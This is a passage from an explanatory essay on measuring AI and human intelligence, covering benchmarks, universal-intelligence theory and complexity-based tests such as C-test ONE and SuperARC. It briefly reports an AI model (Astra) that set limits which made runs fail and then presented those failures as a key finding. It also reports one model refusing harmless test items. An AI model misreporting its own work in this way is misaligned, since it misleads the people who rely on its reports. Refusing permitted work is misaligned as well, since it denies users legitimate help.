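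Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the tested models' output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's style. The models did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Epoch had already removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try.

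*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) covers the two models that now lead the index, where they are roughly level. It reports averages of 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 82% for Fable 5.2. Neither met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

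In both rounds, the index was a poor guide to how well the leading models would do Epoch's work. In October, models three points apart on the index tied on the work. In November, the models differed by 17 points on the work despite nearly tying on the index.

The size of the gap is uncertain. Suppose there were 11 tasks, as in October, and the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. The average difference would then have a standard error of about 7.5 points. A gap of 17 points would be a little over twice that, so it is probably not just luck, but the gap in a larger sample could easily be 5 or 30 points. The tasks also all come from one organisation, whose staff mostly do research and write about it.

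Hong and colleagues also note that models may be meeting the easier criteria, and a person still has to find and fix the remaining mistakes, so a score of 82% doesn't mean that a model is 82% of the way to doing the job. The business professor Ethan Mollick, who used Fable 5.2 before its launch, reached a similar view. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he calls the model general and often expert, but so uneven that it falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. The gaps are harder to describe now that simple errors no longer explain them.

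### From benchmark scores to universal intelligence

All these results measure performance on tasks that people chose. Inferring universal intelligence from them requires a further argument, because that measure gives nearly all its weight to environments with short programs. The ability to design a clear chart or prepare a tax return therefore has almost no effect on the score.

Legg's method of ranking by hand can help here because it works well when one agent extends another. A language model that lets its own Q-learning program play the game should earn about as much reward as that program from then on, and it could switch to something stronger if the program did badly. If the model picks sensible programs and tries to collect the reward, it should rank at least level with the table learners and well above Deep Blue.

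This argument is weakest in the opening rounds. In an environment where each reward counts half as much as the one before, the first three rounds carry seven-eighths of the total, so no Q-learning program has time to learn. The model has to guess a simple rule from very little evidence. Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 suggests it can, though random programs may be harder to work out than games that people designed.

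On balance, Legg's 2008 argument no longer applies to a leading language model that keeps its conversation history and can use tools, though it still applies to chess programs. It may even apply to the same language model if the tester clears the conversation after every round, because the model would still have broad knowledge but could not learn that an unmarked button gives a reward.

Language models are much harder to rank against one another on the universal scale. GPT-6 Astra scores more than 30 points above o1-mini on Epoch's index, a gap that represents over two years of progress. But if both models can already learn simple patterns, that gap might correspond to a tiny difference in universal intelligence, and o1-mini could even rank higher if it found the simplest patterns one round sooner.

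A small version of the AIQ test could check this. With 200 random programs of 100 rounds each, a model would give 20,000 replies. If its scores had a standard deviation of 60 points across programs, the margin of error would be about 8 points. The margin would be smaller when comparing two models on the same programs. The test could show whether o1-mini is far behind GPT-6 Astra at learning simple patterns, but it probably couldn't rank Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

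## Placing humans on the scale

A person could also take the small AIQ test. At four seconds per move, its 20,000 rounds would take about 22 hours. The result would show how that person compares with models that took the same test, but nobody can say how far any of them is from the top, because no program can compute AIXI, which has the highest possible score. *From AGI to ASI* notes that researchers can only approach AIXI from below, with stronger and stronger agents.

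Ordinary intelligence tests don't help place humans on the scale, because they rank people only against one another. They also leave out everything that people can't do, a point on which Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher François Chollet. Test designers have no reason to include a task that every person fails, and they judge a test by whether it predicts things people value, such as success at school. Such a test can't reveal a weakness that all people share. Most AI benchmarks have the same limitation, since people write those too. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, complains that many people expect AI to overtake humans, yet no one can clearly say how wide the gap is.

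There is little direct evidence of where humans fall on the universal scale. In the 2011 trial, 20 people scored about the same as Q-learning. A 2014 forum post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, argues that humans would probably score very low on AIXI's scale because we would be hopeless at predicting a complicated Turing machine picked at random. A commenter correctly replies that nothing with limited computing power could predict such a machine. Complicated machines also have very little weight in the score.

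Legg's method of ranking by hand gives a rough lower limit for humans. A patient adult with pencil and paper can do everything a table learner does. If the test counts rounds rather than seconds, the adult should do about as well as the table learner, and can abandon the table after noticing a pattern the table misses. With a computer, the adult could write and run the same programs as a language model. People with computers probably rank fairly close to the leading models, though a model may need fewer rounds to find a simple rule.

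Without paper, the same adult would rank lower. Suppose an environment shows a random digit each round and rewards the agent for repeating the digit from 50 rounds earlier. The program for this environment is only a few lines long, so the environment has far more weight than chess. Hardly anyone can keep 50 changing digits in mind, but anyone who knew the rule could follow it with a notepad.

### Are people general or specialised?

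Yampolskiy calls an agent general if it can learn anything another agent can learn. By this definition, a single counterexample shows that people are not general. He lists several things that programs can do and unaided people cannot, such as estimating a speaker's face from a voice, recovering a password from the sound of typing, and telling from a retinal photograph whether someone smokes.

Another of his examples comes from Chollet. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a page. When researchers asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. The two tasks differ by one word, so their programs are almost equally long and universal intelligence gives them almost equal weight. An agent that does well at one and badly at the other is therefore specialised in a way that affects its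 score.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has a thought experiment in which a surgeon cuts an infant's optic nerve and reconnects its fibres, about a million of them, in a random order. All the information still reaches the brain, but LeCun is sure the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the visual cortex relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture.

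A random order of a million fibres takes about 18 million bits to describe, so a world scrambled in this way has practically no weight in Legg and Hutter's sum. But a program of perhaps a few hundred bits can generate an order that looks random, and the child would find that order just as hard. LeCun's point therefore applies to the universal scale too, though with less force than the longest-route result.

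The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes a public argument that LeCun's view started in December 2025. On a podcast, LeCun said that using "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence makes no sense, because human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He had made the same case in a talk, reported in Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence*, where he said that we can think only of problems we are able to imagine.

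Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree. He calls a system general if its architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and large AI models both approximately meet this condition.

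They also disagreed about chess. LeCun said that people are terrible at it because they don't have the memory to search through many possible moves. Hassabis found it more remarkable that people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors developed the case for specialisation in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since a program that plays much better is not particularly hard to write. They also reply directly to Hassabis that people have neither universal intelligence nor general intelligence in his sense. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, they argue, its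 limited memory, time and attention restrict it to "only a tiny sliver of possible problems."

That last argument applies equally to every finite agent. There are 2^1,048,576 different yes-or-no rules for 20 binary inputs, and hardly any of them have a description much shorter than a million bits. Bats, people and GPT-6 Astra can all handle only a tiny fraction of these rules, so the size of that fraction doesn't help rank agents.

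Hassabis's condition, by contrast, is too easy to meet. A very slow learner that tries every program in turn could count as general if given unlimited time. Universal intelligence is stricter because it favours agents that learn quickly.

The best evidence for human breadth is historical. A commenter on the 2014 post points out that people became chemical engineers and programmers, although evolution had never produced a specialist in either field. This is hard to reconcile with Goldfeder and colleagues' claim that people adapt superbly within the range of tasks they evolved for. The post's author answers that a little understanding and planning may achieve a lot, and that society took a long time to develop its present abilities. That explains how people came to do such work, but they are still the only animals that have done it.

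People can learn an enormous range of useful skills, but they also fail at some very simple tasks that they had no evolutionary reason to master. LeCun and Hassabis could probably agree on that much. Legg and Hutter's scale gives heavy weight to failures at simple tasks, so it places unaided people lower than their achievements suggest.

Yampolskiy suggests that by Legg's definition, AI may already have been smarter than any individual person by 2020. He argues that an agent combining that year's programs for translation, games, art and so on would beat any person on average across all possible problems, though perhaps not humanity as a whole. This does not follow, because translating hundreds of languages and winning at Go are complex tasks that together carry almost no weight in Legg's measure. The case is much stronger for a current language model that can write its own learning programs.

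### From the village idiot to Einstein

How much of the scale "human level" covers depends on how much people differ from one another. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks it covers a short stretch. He places a mouse and a chimpanzee far apart but the village idiot and Einstein almost at the same point, because human brains are nearly identical compared with those of other animals. If he is right, a steadily improving AI might take decades to reach the village idiot and hardly any time to pass Einstein.

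The psychiatrist Scott Alexander found this convincing until he saw evidence from the researcher Katja Grace, which he discusses in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). Her evidence showed that in one game after another, programs had taken decades to progress from the level of poor human players to that of the best. AI Impacts collects several such cases in *The range of human intelligence* and has since added StarCraft and image recognition.

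| Skill | Part of the human range | Time AI took |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating of 1300 to 2800 | About 40 years |
| Draughts | Beginner to better than any human | Over 30 years |
| Go | Most of the range from beginner to top professional | About 25 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high-level professional | About 20 years |
| Recognising images | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |
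| *Jeopardy!* | Weaker champion to better than the best | 2–3 years |

Human chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2800 for the world champion. Every 400-point gap multiplies the stronger player's expected odds by ten, so the formula gives the beginner about one chance in 100,000 against the champion. Outside games, AI Impacts mentions a Putnam mathematics competition in which a third of the entrants scored zero and one person scored 100. It also cites a 1957 study in which a laboratory's top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as its least productive. Both groups were already selected, so the full human range should be wider, at least in performance.

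The slow cases are mostly board games, for which engineers wrote special programs. AI Impacts warns that other skills may be different. General models can now improve faster, as their six months of progress on *Slay the Spire* showed.

Scott Alexander considers several explanations for why people with similar brains get such different results. One is that most people may use their brains very inefficiently for chess. He compares this to a girl whose powerful gaming computer is locked so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it manages only a couple of operations per second. Grace's explanation is harmful mutations. Breaking a random part can easily make a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design. Large differences between people are therefore weak evidence of how hard it is to build a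 mind at either end of the range.

He suggests that the human range is huge. On an imaginary "zoological IQ" scale, a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The village idiot is far above the chimpanzee, but three quarters of the scale lies between the village idiot and Einstein. An AI that started at 0 and gained 4 points a year would match the chimpanzee after 5 years and Einstein after 50.

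The numbers on that scale are invented, but real measurements also leave it unclear whether chimpanzees are closer to mice or to humans. The encephalization quotient, which compares brain size with body size, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 against 2), but the step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (fivefold against threefold). Under Stevens's distinction between kinds of scale, we can't say which gap is wider unless we know whether differences or ratios are meaningful.

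The universal scale probably places humans in a narrow range, because it gives very little weight to the environments in which Einstein would have a large advantage. This supports Yudkowsky's picture, but only on this scale, which may also place people close to fairly simple learning algorithms.

### Rating the tasks instead of the test takers

IQ scores depend on the other people who take the test, and Epoch's index depends on the other models. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, avoid this dependence by rating what each task demands. Their method, ADeLe, has 18 scales. Eleven are for abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five are for fields of knowledge. The last two are for how unusual a task is and for what they call its volume, the amount of work it involves.

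Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above, and has a written guide that describes every level and gives three example questions for each. Zhou and colleagues had a language model follow these guides to rate 16,108 questions from existing benchmarks on all 18 scales.

For example, suppose Sally leaves her marble in a basket and goes away, and Anne moves it to a box. To answer the question of where Sally will look for it, an agent has to realise that Sally doesn't know about the move. The question may be level 4 for understanding other minds and is level 0 for quantitative reasoning. An agent's ability on each scale is estimated from how its success rate falls as the level of the questions rises. An agent with an ability of 2 in understanding other minds would probably fail the question about Sally, however good it was at arithmetic.

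Volume has its own scale because test designers often make a test harder by adding more items of the same kind. Someone who gets 95% of simple additions right will get ten in a row right only 60% of the time, even though each addition is no harder.

Neither the ratings nor the abilities depend on which other agents take the test, so the same scales can measure people and machines. But level 3 in attention may not be as hard to reach as level 3 in comprehension. An agent at level 3 in both might be exceptional by human standards in one and ordinary in the other.

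### What share of the world could answer?

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to give the levels a common meaning by estimating what share of the world's population would succeed at each. They begin with questions that people have already answered, taken from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds; TIMSS, which tests younger pupils in mathematics and science; and three collections of questions given mostly to adults. They leave out questions that need a picture.

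In one PISA question, students have to work out how fast a man called Bernard walks. They are given the length of his steps, 0.80 metres, and the formula n/P = 140, where n is his number of steps per minute and P is the length of each step in metres. He takes 112 steps a minute, so he walks 89.6 metres a minute, or about 5.4 kilometres an hour. In the PISA sample, 19% of students got it right.

A language model rates the question on the ADeLe scales. Romero and colleagues then give a language model the question, the 19% figure and a description of the students, and ask what share of all people in the world would answer correctly under similar exam conditions. The model has to allow for people's ages, schooling and health, and for how much they have forgotten since school. The estimated share p gives the question's level:

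L = −log_B(p)

The base B sets how much rarer success becomes with each level. With B = 10, a question that 10% of the world can answer is at level 1, one that 1% can answer is at level 2, and one that 0.1% can answer is at level 3. In one part of their paper, Romero and colleagues add half a level to everything, so 1% gives 2.5, but the steps between levels stay the same.

These calculated levels are compared with the ones from the ADeLe guides, using for each scale only the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other. The guides were written with an assumed base of 10 for every scale, but the fitted bases are very different.

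| Scale | Success becomes rarer per level by a factor of | Over two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 1,000 |
| Attention | 17 | 300 |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 | 45 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 26 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 3 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 1.6 |

An agent that rises from level 1 to level 3 in attention therefore passes far more people than one that makes the same rise in comprehension. Once the scales are comparable, Romero and colleagues find that, relative to people, current AI is further ahead in knowledge than in other abilities. This fits the common impression that language models are extremely well read.

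The bases are shaky estimates, each taken from a straight line through at most five averages, one per level. For understanding other minds, the line sloped the wrong way, so questions with higher ratings came out as easier. Romero and colleagues attribute this to having very few questions at levels 3 and 4.

### How far to trust the estimates

To check the extrapolation, Romero and colleagues gave language models the results of one group, such as women or the people of one country, and asked them to predict the results of everyone who took the test. For the ICAR reasoning questions, the models' average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 points if the group's own success rate was used as the prediction. For PISA, the models' error was 9 to 11 points.

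The models did much worse on TIMSS, with errors of 12 to 16 points. The group's unadjusted success rate was off by 13 points, so most of the models were no improvement on it. They also ranked the questions by difficulty less accurately. Their predictions correlated with the true results at 0.53 to 0.71, compared with an average of 0.83 for the unadjusted rates.

The correlation was about 0.59 for a cluster of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, but about 0.02 for another that included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues see this as a sign that the method fails predictably as cultural distance grows. But most of the world's population lives outside the English-speaking countries, so the method is weakest for the people who make up most of a world average.

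No one can check the final step, because nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of humanity. The models also give different estimates. On the ICAR questions, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates for the world differed from the test takers' results by an average of 17 points, and Grok 3's by 34.

Measuring errors in percentage points also hides how much more they matter for difficult questions. If the model's estimate is 3 points too high, the level hardly changes when the true share is 50%, but it drops from 2 to 1.4 when the true share is 1%. An average error of 3 points is therefore far too large for questions that few people can answer, which are the most useful for placing strong AI.

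The procedure is better than comparing a model with whichever students or colleagues were available, because it specifies which people the model is compared with. But its levels for hard questions will remain guesses until someone tests a broader sample of people.

### The median person and the ten-year research field

Human level depends on the reference population, the group of people whose performance defines it. Romero and colleagues use everyone alive, including babies and people with dementia, and acknowledge that this makes human level easier for AI to reach. METR's time horizon uses skilled professionals instead. On the same task, a model can easily perform above the level of the first group and below that of the second.

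*From AGI to ASI* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. According to the paper, the first AGI should be superhuman at many tasks, because today's models already are.

Matching the median on every one of many tasks takes more than ordinary ability. If skills at ten tasks were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be in the top half on all ten, and about 38% would be in the top half on at least six. But people who are good at one task tend to be good at others, so more than one in 1,024 would pass all ten. Still, a system weak at one task might fail a strict version of the definition while doing better than nearly everyone.

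The marker for artificial superintelligence (ASI) is far higher. On virtually any task, a system must reliably do better in about a year than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts would in ten years of work on that one problem. For 20,000 experts, that is 200,000 person-years, roughly the effort of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. A system that equalled human experts at everything would fall between the two markers.

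Yampolskiy uses the same terms differently. His AGI must be able to learn anything that any agent can learn, so it is by definition a superintelligence, and a system at the median human level would not count. People who agree about what a system can do may therefore still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

### Tools and culture move the human mark

The human level at arithmetic depends more on which tools are allowed than on which person is tested. Yampolskiy imagines a company that announces a human-level AI, which then fails when a customer asks it to multiply 317 by 913. The company explains that most people can't do that either. Most people can't do it in their heads, but most could get the answer, 289,421, with a pencil, and almost anyone could with a phone.

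Language models' scores depend on the software around them, which makes it hard to separate the agent from its tools. For people, the boundary is even harder to draw, because education is also a kind of tool. Someone who has learned to write numbers in columns can do multiplications that equally clever people could not do before anyone had invented the method. If we take away everything people got from their culture, we also take away language, and without it they could not take most tests.

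If we let people use any tool, including AI, they can copy a model's answers and score as high as the model. No available model could then ever be far above human level on a written exam. *From AGI to ASI* extends this argument to superintelligence, which humans could in theory match at any task by first building one and then asking it to do the task.

This is why its marker for ASI gives the experts only the technology and culture of 2010, since ten years would not be enough for them to build a superintelligence from that starting point. The paper also considers calling a system an ASI if adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its results. That definition would allow for new tools, but it might be much harder to meet, since people with AI may stay useful for a long time. The paper rejects it partly because readers might conclude that such a system would make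 people obsolete, although it would still need people to decide which results are worth having.

Romero and colleagues' levels can drift too, because the share of people who can answer a given question changes as schooling spreads and populations age. The researchers would fix the unit, as scientists did with the metre, which began as a fraction of the distance from the North Pole to the equator but can stay the same even if that distance changes. The levels would then compare agents with the world population of 2025, and later generations of people could move up or down the scale.

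A fixed date keeps the human benchmark constant, but it can also make a direct comparison impossible. Nobody can assemble 20,000 experts who know nothing discovered since 2010. An evaluator would have to use the historical record instead, and test whether an AI system given only a field's knowledge as of 2000 could outdo what its researchers had achieved by 2010.

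## Measuring agents above the human range

Epoch's index estimates a question's difficulty from who gets it right. If no person or AI system can answer either of two questions, the index can't show which is harder. A higher difficulty always fits the results slightly better, so there is no best estimate for either question. The same problem arises for an agent that gets everything right, because no finite ability fits its results best. Estimating what share of the world's people could answer each question doesn't help either, since the share is zero for both. Evaluators can add harder questions once a stronger agent exists, but they can't build that part of the scale in advance.

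Testers can avoid this by starting from the answer. Anyone who multiplies two large primes knows the product's factors, however hard they are for others to find. Similarly, a tester can write a rule, use it to generate a sequence, and show only the sequence. The tester then knows the correct continuation without having to discover the rule, and can calculate the question's difficulty before anyone attempts it.

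### Sequences with one defensible continuation

José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published the original C-test, a letter-series test, in 1998. Short programs for a very simple computer generated the series, and each series's Levin complexity gave its difficulty.

Many rules fit any short series, so the C-test admitted a series only if it was "unquestionable", meaning that every rule that produces the visible letters and is about as short as the shortest one gives the same next letter. The series a, b, c, a passes because all the short rules continue it with b. The series a, b, b, c, c fails because "write the nth letter n times" continues it with c, while "write one a, then every letter twice", a rule of about the same length, continues it with d. Legg and Hutter note that this kind of requirement makes the test easier to score and less sensitive to the reference machine.

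The simple computer had no facts about the world built in, though. Someone who knows the kings of England can easily continue "William I, William II, Henry I", but a program for that computer would have to spell out every name, so the series would count as very hard.

### A language model as the reference machine

In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) replaces the simple computer with a language model and calls the new test C-test ONE. The prompt serves as the program, and the text the model writes while reasoning serves as its working memory. With unlimited room for that text, a language model can in principle carry out any computation. The main reference machine is Qwen3-14B, a model small enough to run on one modest graphics card.

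Hernández-Orallo measures a prompt's length using the model's own probabilities rather than by counting words or characters, because some words are much more predictable than others. A piece of text to which the model assigns probability p is −log₂ p bits long, so a word with a probability of one half is 1 bit long and a word with a probability of one in a thousand is about 10 bits long. "The kings and queens of England" is a short program on this machine, as it should be if the scale is to reflect what educated people find easy.

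The difficulty of a sequence is then

Kt = the smallest value of [cost of a hint, given the visible terms + log₂(tokens used)]

among the hints that let the reference machine continue the sequence correctly. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes. If the machine needs no hint, only the logarithm remains, which is about 8 to 13 bits.

This sum measures difficulty because it reflects how long it could take to find the rule with a search method that Leonid Levin described in 1973. Someone who doesn't know the rule could try hints in order, starting with those that take the fewest bits, and give each a share of the available time. The search would succeed within roughly 2^(bits in the hint) × (tokens used) steps, and Kt is the logarithm of that number. Each extra bit of difficulty therefore doubles the maximum number of steps the search could need.

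### Stars, tastes and days of the week

One item in the test begins "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday" and continues with 3 stars, salty and wednesday. The stars then start again from 1, followed by bitter and thursday, and the thirteenth term is 2 stars.

The rule alternates between Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week. Its shortest full statement is 131.5 bits long, measured with Qwen3-14B. Another rule counts as a serious rival only if it is at most 20.6 bits longer. This margin is the length of the shortest exception clause, so adding "except at the next term" to the correct rule is not enough to create a rival.

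After five terms the sequence is still ambiguous, because the rule "repeat these five terms" has a complexity of 138.9 bits, which is within the limit of 152.1. After 13 terms, the simplest rival rule that Hernández-Orallo's procedure found has a complexity of 165.0 bits, which is above the limit, so the test displays 13 terms.

To find the difficulty, the procedure gives Qwen3-14B those terms with various hints. With no hint, the model fails because it goes back to "sweet" after the four tastes shown. The hint "basic tastes" takes 30.8 bits and leads to the same mistake. The hint "5 basic tastes" takes 31.6 bits, and with it the model succeeds after 1,184 tokens of reasoning. The base-2 logarithm of 1,184 is 10.2, so the difficulty is 31.6 + 10.2 = 41.8 bits. The hint takes far fewer bits than the full rule because the visible terms already show the rest of the pattern.

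The twelve language models tested each attempted this item three times, and 14 of the 36 attempts were correct. The most common wrong answer again went from "bitter" back to "sweet", leaving out "umami". A person who learned at school that there are four basic tastes could reasonably defend that answer. "Unquestionable" therefore means that the alternatives are more complex to state on a particular machine, a weaker claim than saying no sensible person would choose them.

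### What the twelve models could solve

A more capable model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, wrote the rules for 151 items around themes such as chess openings and the Beaufort scale of wind strength. Repeated runs of each rule gave consistent sequences for 107 items. Of these, 71 were unquestionable when tested on Qwen3-14B. Qwen continued 51 of them, 15 without help and the rest with a hint or the full rule. Hernández-Orallo calls these 51 items certified. Testers can cheaply replace any items that leak into training data. He estimates that the Gemini calls for 100 new valid items would cost about $140.

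The models ranged from Qwen2.5-1.5B, which can run on a laptop, to GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model had to give the next five terms, and an attempt counted only if all five were right.

| Difficulty in bits | Items | Success, all twelve models | Success, six strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

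The correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79. A model's ability on this scale is the difficulty at which its fitted chance of success is one half. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the twelve models, the fitted chance falls from two thirds at 129 bits to one third at 190 bits, so its ability is about 160 bits. Ten of the models also appear on Epoch's index, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.76.

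Agreement with Epoch's index supports the scale only in the range where current models solve some items and fail others. Above that range, it is more relevant how well the bits would have worked for someone who had only weaker models. Claude Haiku 4.5's fitted success rate drops below one third at 105 bits, so its results give little evidence about the order of harder items. The six strongest models solved a larger share of the items at 100–150 bits than of those at 150–190, and the smallest share of those above 190. The difficulties, which don't use any of these models' scores, therefore put the items in roughly the order in which stronger models could solve them.

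### The items above 190 bits

The hardest certified item is at 380 bits. GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted chance of success is below one third between 190 and 380 bits, the range Hernández-Orallo calls the supra-intelligence window for that model.

One of the items at 303 bits begins red 1, yellow 9, green 21, brown 71. The colours are those of snooker balls in order of value and are easy to continue. Each number takes six steps to work out. Brown, the fourth ball, is worth 4 points, and 4 × 4 is 16. The square of 16 is 256, whose digits add up to 13. Adding the position, 4, gives 17, and reversing the digits gives 71. The last step halves even numbers, so 71 stays the same. Qwen3-14B could continue the sequence only when it had the entire rule, at 290.4 bits, and 6,000 tokens to carry it out. None of the 36 attempts was right, though nearly all continued the colours correctly.

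Every model failed the same five of the ten items in the window on every attempt. A scale fitted to results cannot order these five, whereas C-test ONE puts them at 192, 213, 255, 303 and 303 bits. Of the scales for current models described so far, only C-test ONE calculates such an order instead of relying on someone's judgement. Only stronger agents can show whether the order is right. Some may already exist, because the twelve models tested did not include GPT-6 Astra or its successors.

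Ten items are also very few. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of them on most of its attempts, so its true success rate in this range could be anywhere from 3% to 56%, and the results do not establish that it is below one third. An agent that solved five of the ten would be almost impossible to place, since its true rate could be from about 19% to 81%.

At least two of the ten items are probably much easier than their position suggests. Their descriptions contain lists, such as the chess pieces and the colours of the rainbow, which take many bits to encode with Qwen3-14B. The six strongest models solved these two items on 61% and 78% of attempts.

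Another item, at 201 bits, can be answered without finding its rule. The rule keeps two numbers, prints the smaller one as a chemical element, doubles it, and starts again from the bottom when it passes the end of the periodic table. GPT-5.6 Sol found the doubling but missed the second number. Claude Sonnet 5 was right every time, but the test showed 60 terms, enough to reveal that every block of eight elements appears twice, so a model could give the next five terms by copying the last block.

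### What a bit of difficulty means

Hernández-Orallo suggests that the bits form a ratio scale, with a true zero and equal units. The zero is natural because it means there is nothing to find and no time to spend. The units are equal in the sense that each additional bit doubles the work of Levin's search. But GPT-5.6 Sol can't be searching that way, because an ability of 160 bits would correspond to about 10⁴⁸ search steps, far more than any computer could perform. Strong models evidently have much better ways to find a rule, so the bits give an upper limit on the work, and a gain of 20 bits need not be the same improvement at every point on the scale.

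The calculated difficulty can also be too high because the procedure tries only some of the possible hints. For a sequence of reversed month names, the procedure certified "Month names reversed" at 39.5 bits but never tried "Months reversed", which comes to 38.0 bits and would probably have worked.

Errors in the other direction, where a sequence is harder than its description length suggests, are potentially worse. A cipher can have a short rule and produce output that looks random, so a sequence with a short description may be practically unsolvable. C-test ONE excludes most such items by accident, because Qwen3-14B can't work out a standard cipher without running code, even when it has the rule. A stronger reference machine, or one that could run code, might admit them.

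The theory also adds little to the predictions. Leaving out the reasoning time changes the correlation with success from −0.79 to −0.78, and counting the characters in the full description with the lowest total in bits gives −0.70. With 51 items, such differences are hard to tell from chance. The bits do have an advantage on the harder half of the items, where prediction matters most. There, their correlation with the six strongest models' success was −0.48, compared with −0.31 for the length of the original rule.

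### Changing the reference machine

Hernández-Orallo repeated the calculations with two other small models, Phi-4-reasoning and Qwen3-8B.

| | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4-reasoning | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified items | 51 | 38 | 32 |
| Correlation with success | −0.79 | −0.72 | −0.53 |
| Hardest certified item (bits) | 380 | 187 | 190 |
| Reversed months (bits) | 50 | 128 | 114 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted success falls below one third (bits) | 190 | 178 | 283 |

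The three rankings put the twelve models in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. The models' abilities are about 1.5 times as high on Qwen3-8B as on Qwen3-14B, much as a length is a larger number in feet than in metres. The test therefore ranks agents fairly robustly, at least when they differ as much as these twelve do.

Single items are less stable. The reversed-months item is easy for Qwen3-14B, which needs only a three-word hint, while the other two machines need the whole rule. The machines can't be compared on the ten items above 190 bits because only Qwen3-14B could certify them, so the part of the scale meant for stronger agents depends entirely on that one small model. On Qwen3-8B, GPT-5.6 Sol's success would drop below one third only at 283 bits, well past the hardest item Qwen3-8B certified, so Qwen3-8B has no window for GPT-5.6 Sol.

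Every reference machine in the study also learned from much the same human text. The items lean towards English and Western culture, and include British peerage ranks, amendments to the US constitution and the nonsense words of "Jabberwocky". A different composer and reference machine could produce a version for another culture, but nobody has shown that agents would rank in the same order on it.

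Some scores reflect caution as well as ability. Without a fallback, at least one Anthropic model refused to answer on 22 of the 51 items, perhaps because safety filters classified the sequences as attempts to bypass them. The published results use versions with a fallback, which passes refused questions to another model. Another model wrote roughly two fifths of the replies credited to Claude Fable 5.1, so Fable's score describes a combination of models.

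### SuperARC

*SuperARC* (2026), a rival test by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, also starts from algorithmic complexity but gives a much bleaker picture of language models. Models had to give a formula that reproduces each of 100 short binary sequences and 90 sequences of whole numbers. A correct formula that captures the pattern earns full credit, one that lists the positions of the 1s earns a tenth, and one that prints the sequence earns a hundredth. The researchers then multiply the credit by a factor between 0 and 1 for how much the formula compresses the sequence.

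The researchers' main ranking uses only the binary sequences, because models seemed to remember formulas for the others. ChatGPT-4.5 came first among the language models with 0.042. All its formulas were correct, but they only listed positions, so its score was a tenth of its compression factor of 0.419. Fifteen of the 28 language models scored 0.000, including ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. AIXI and the researchers' own method, which they say would get everything right by design, have the perfect score of 1.000.

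In an interview for Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Hector Zenil, who led the work, takes the low scores of newer models as a sign that developers optimise for human-centred tests. The scoring method may also explain them. A model that copies every sequence gets about 0.008, while one that attempts a real formula every time and always gets it wrong gets 0, so newer models may score lower because they attempt formulas more often, even if they are no less able. Copying also scores close to zero when a short binary string has no pattern, although it is then the best description available.

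Hernández-Orallo objects that SuperARC uses a fixed set of sequences and doesn't require each to have a single defensible continuation. For ranking agents, the larger problem is that more than half of the models tie at zero. SuperARC leaves plenty of room for higher scores, but it can't rank the tied models against each other.

### Giving people the same items

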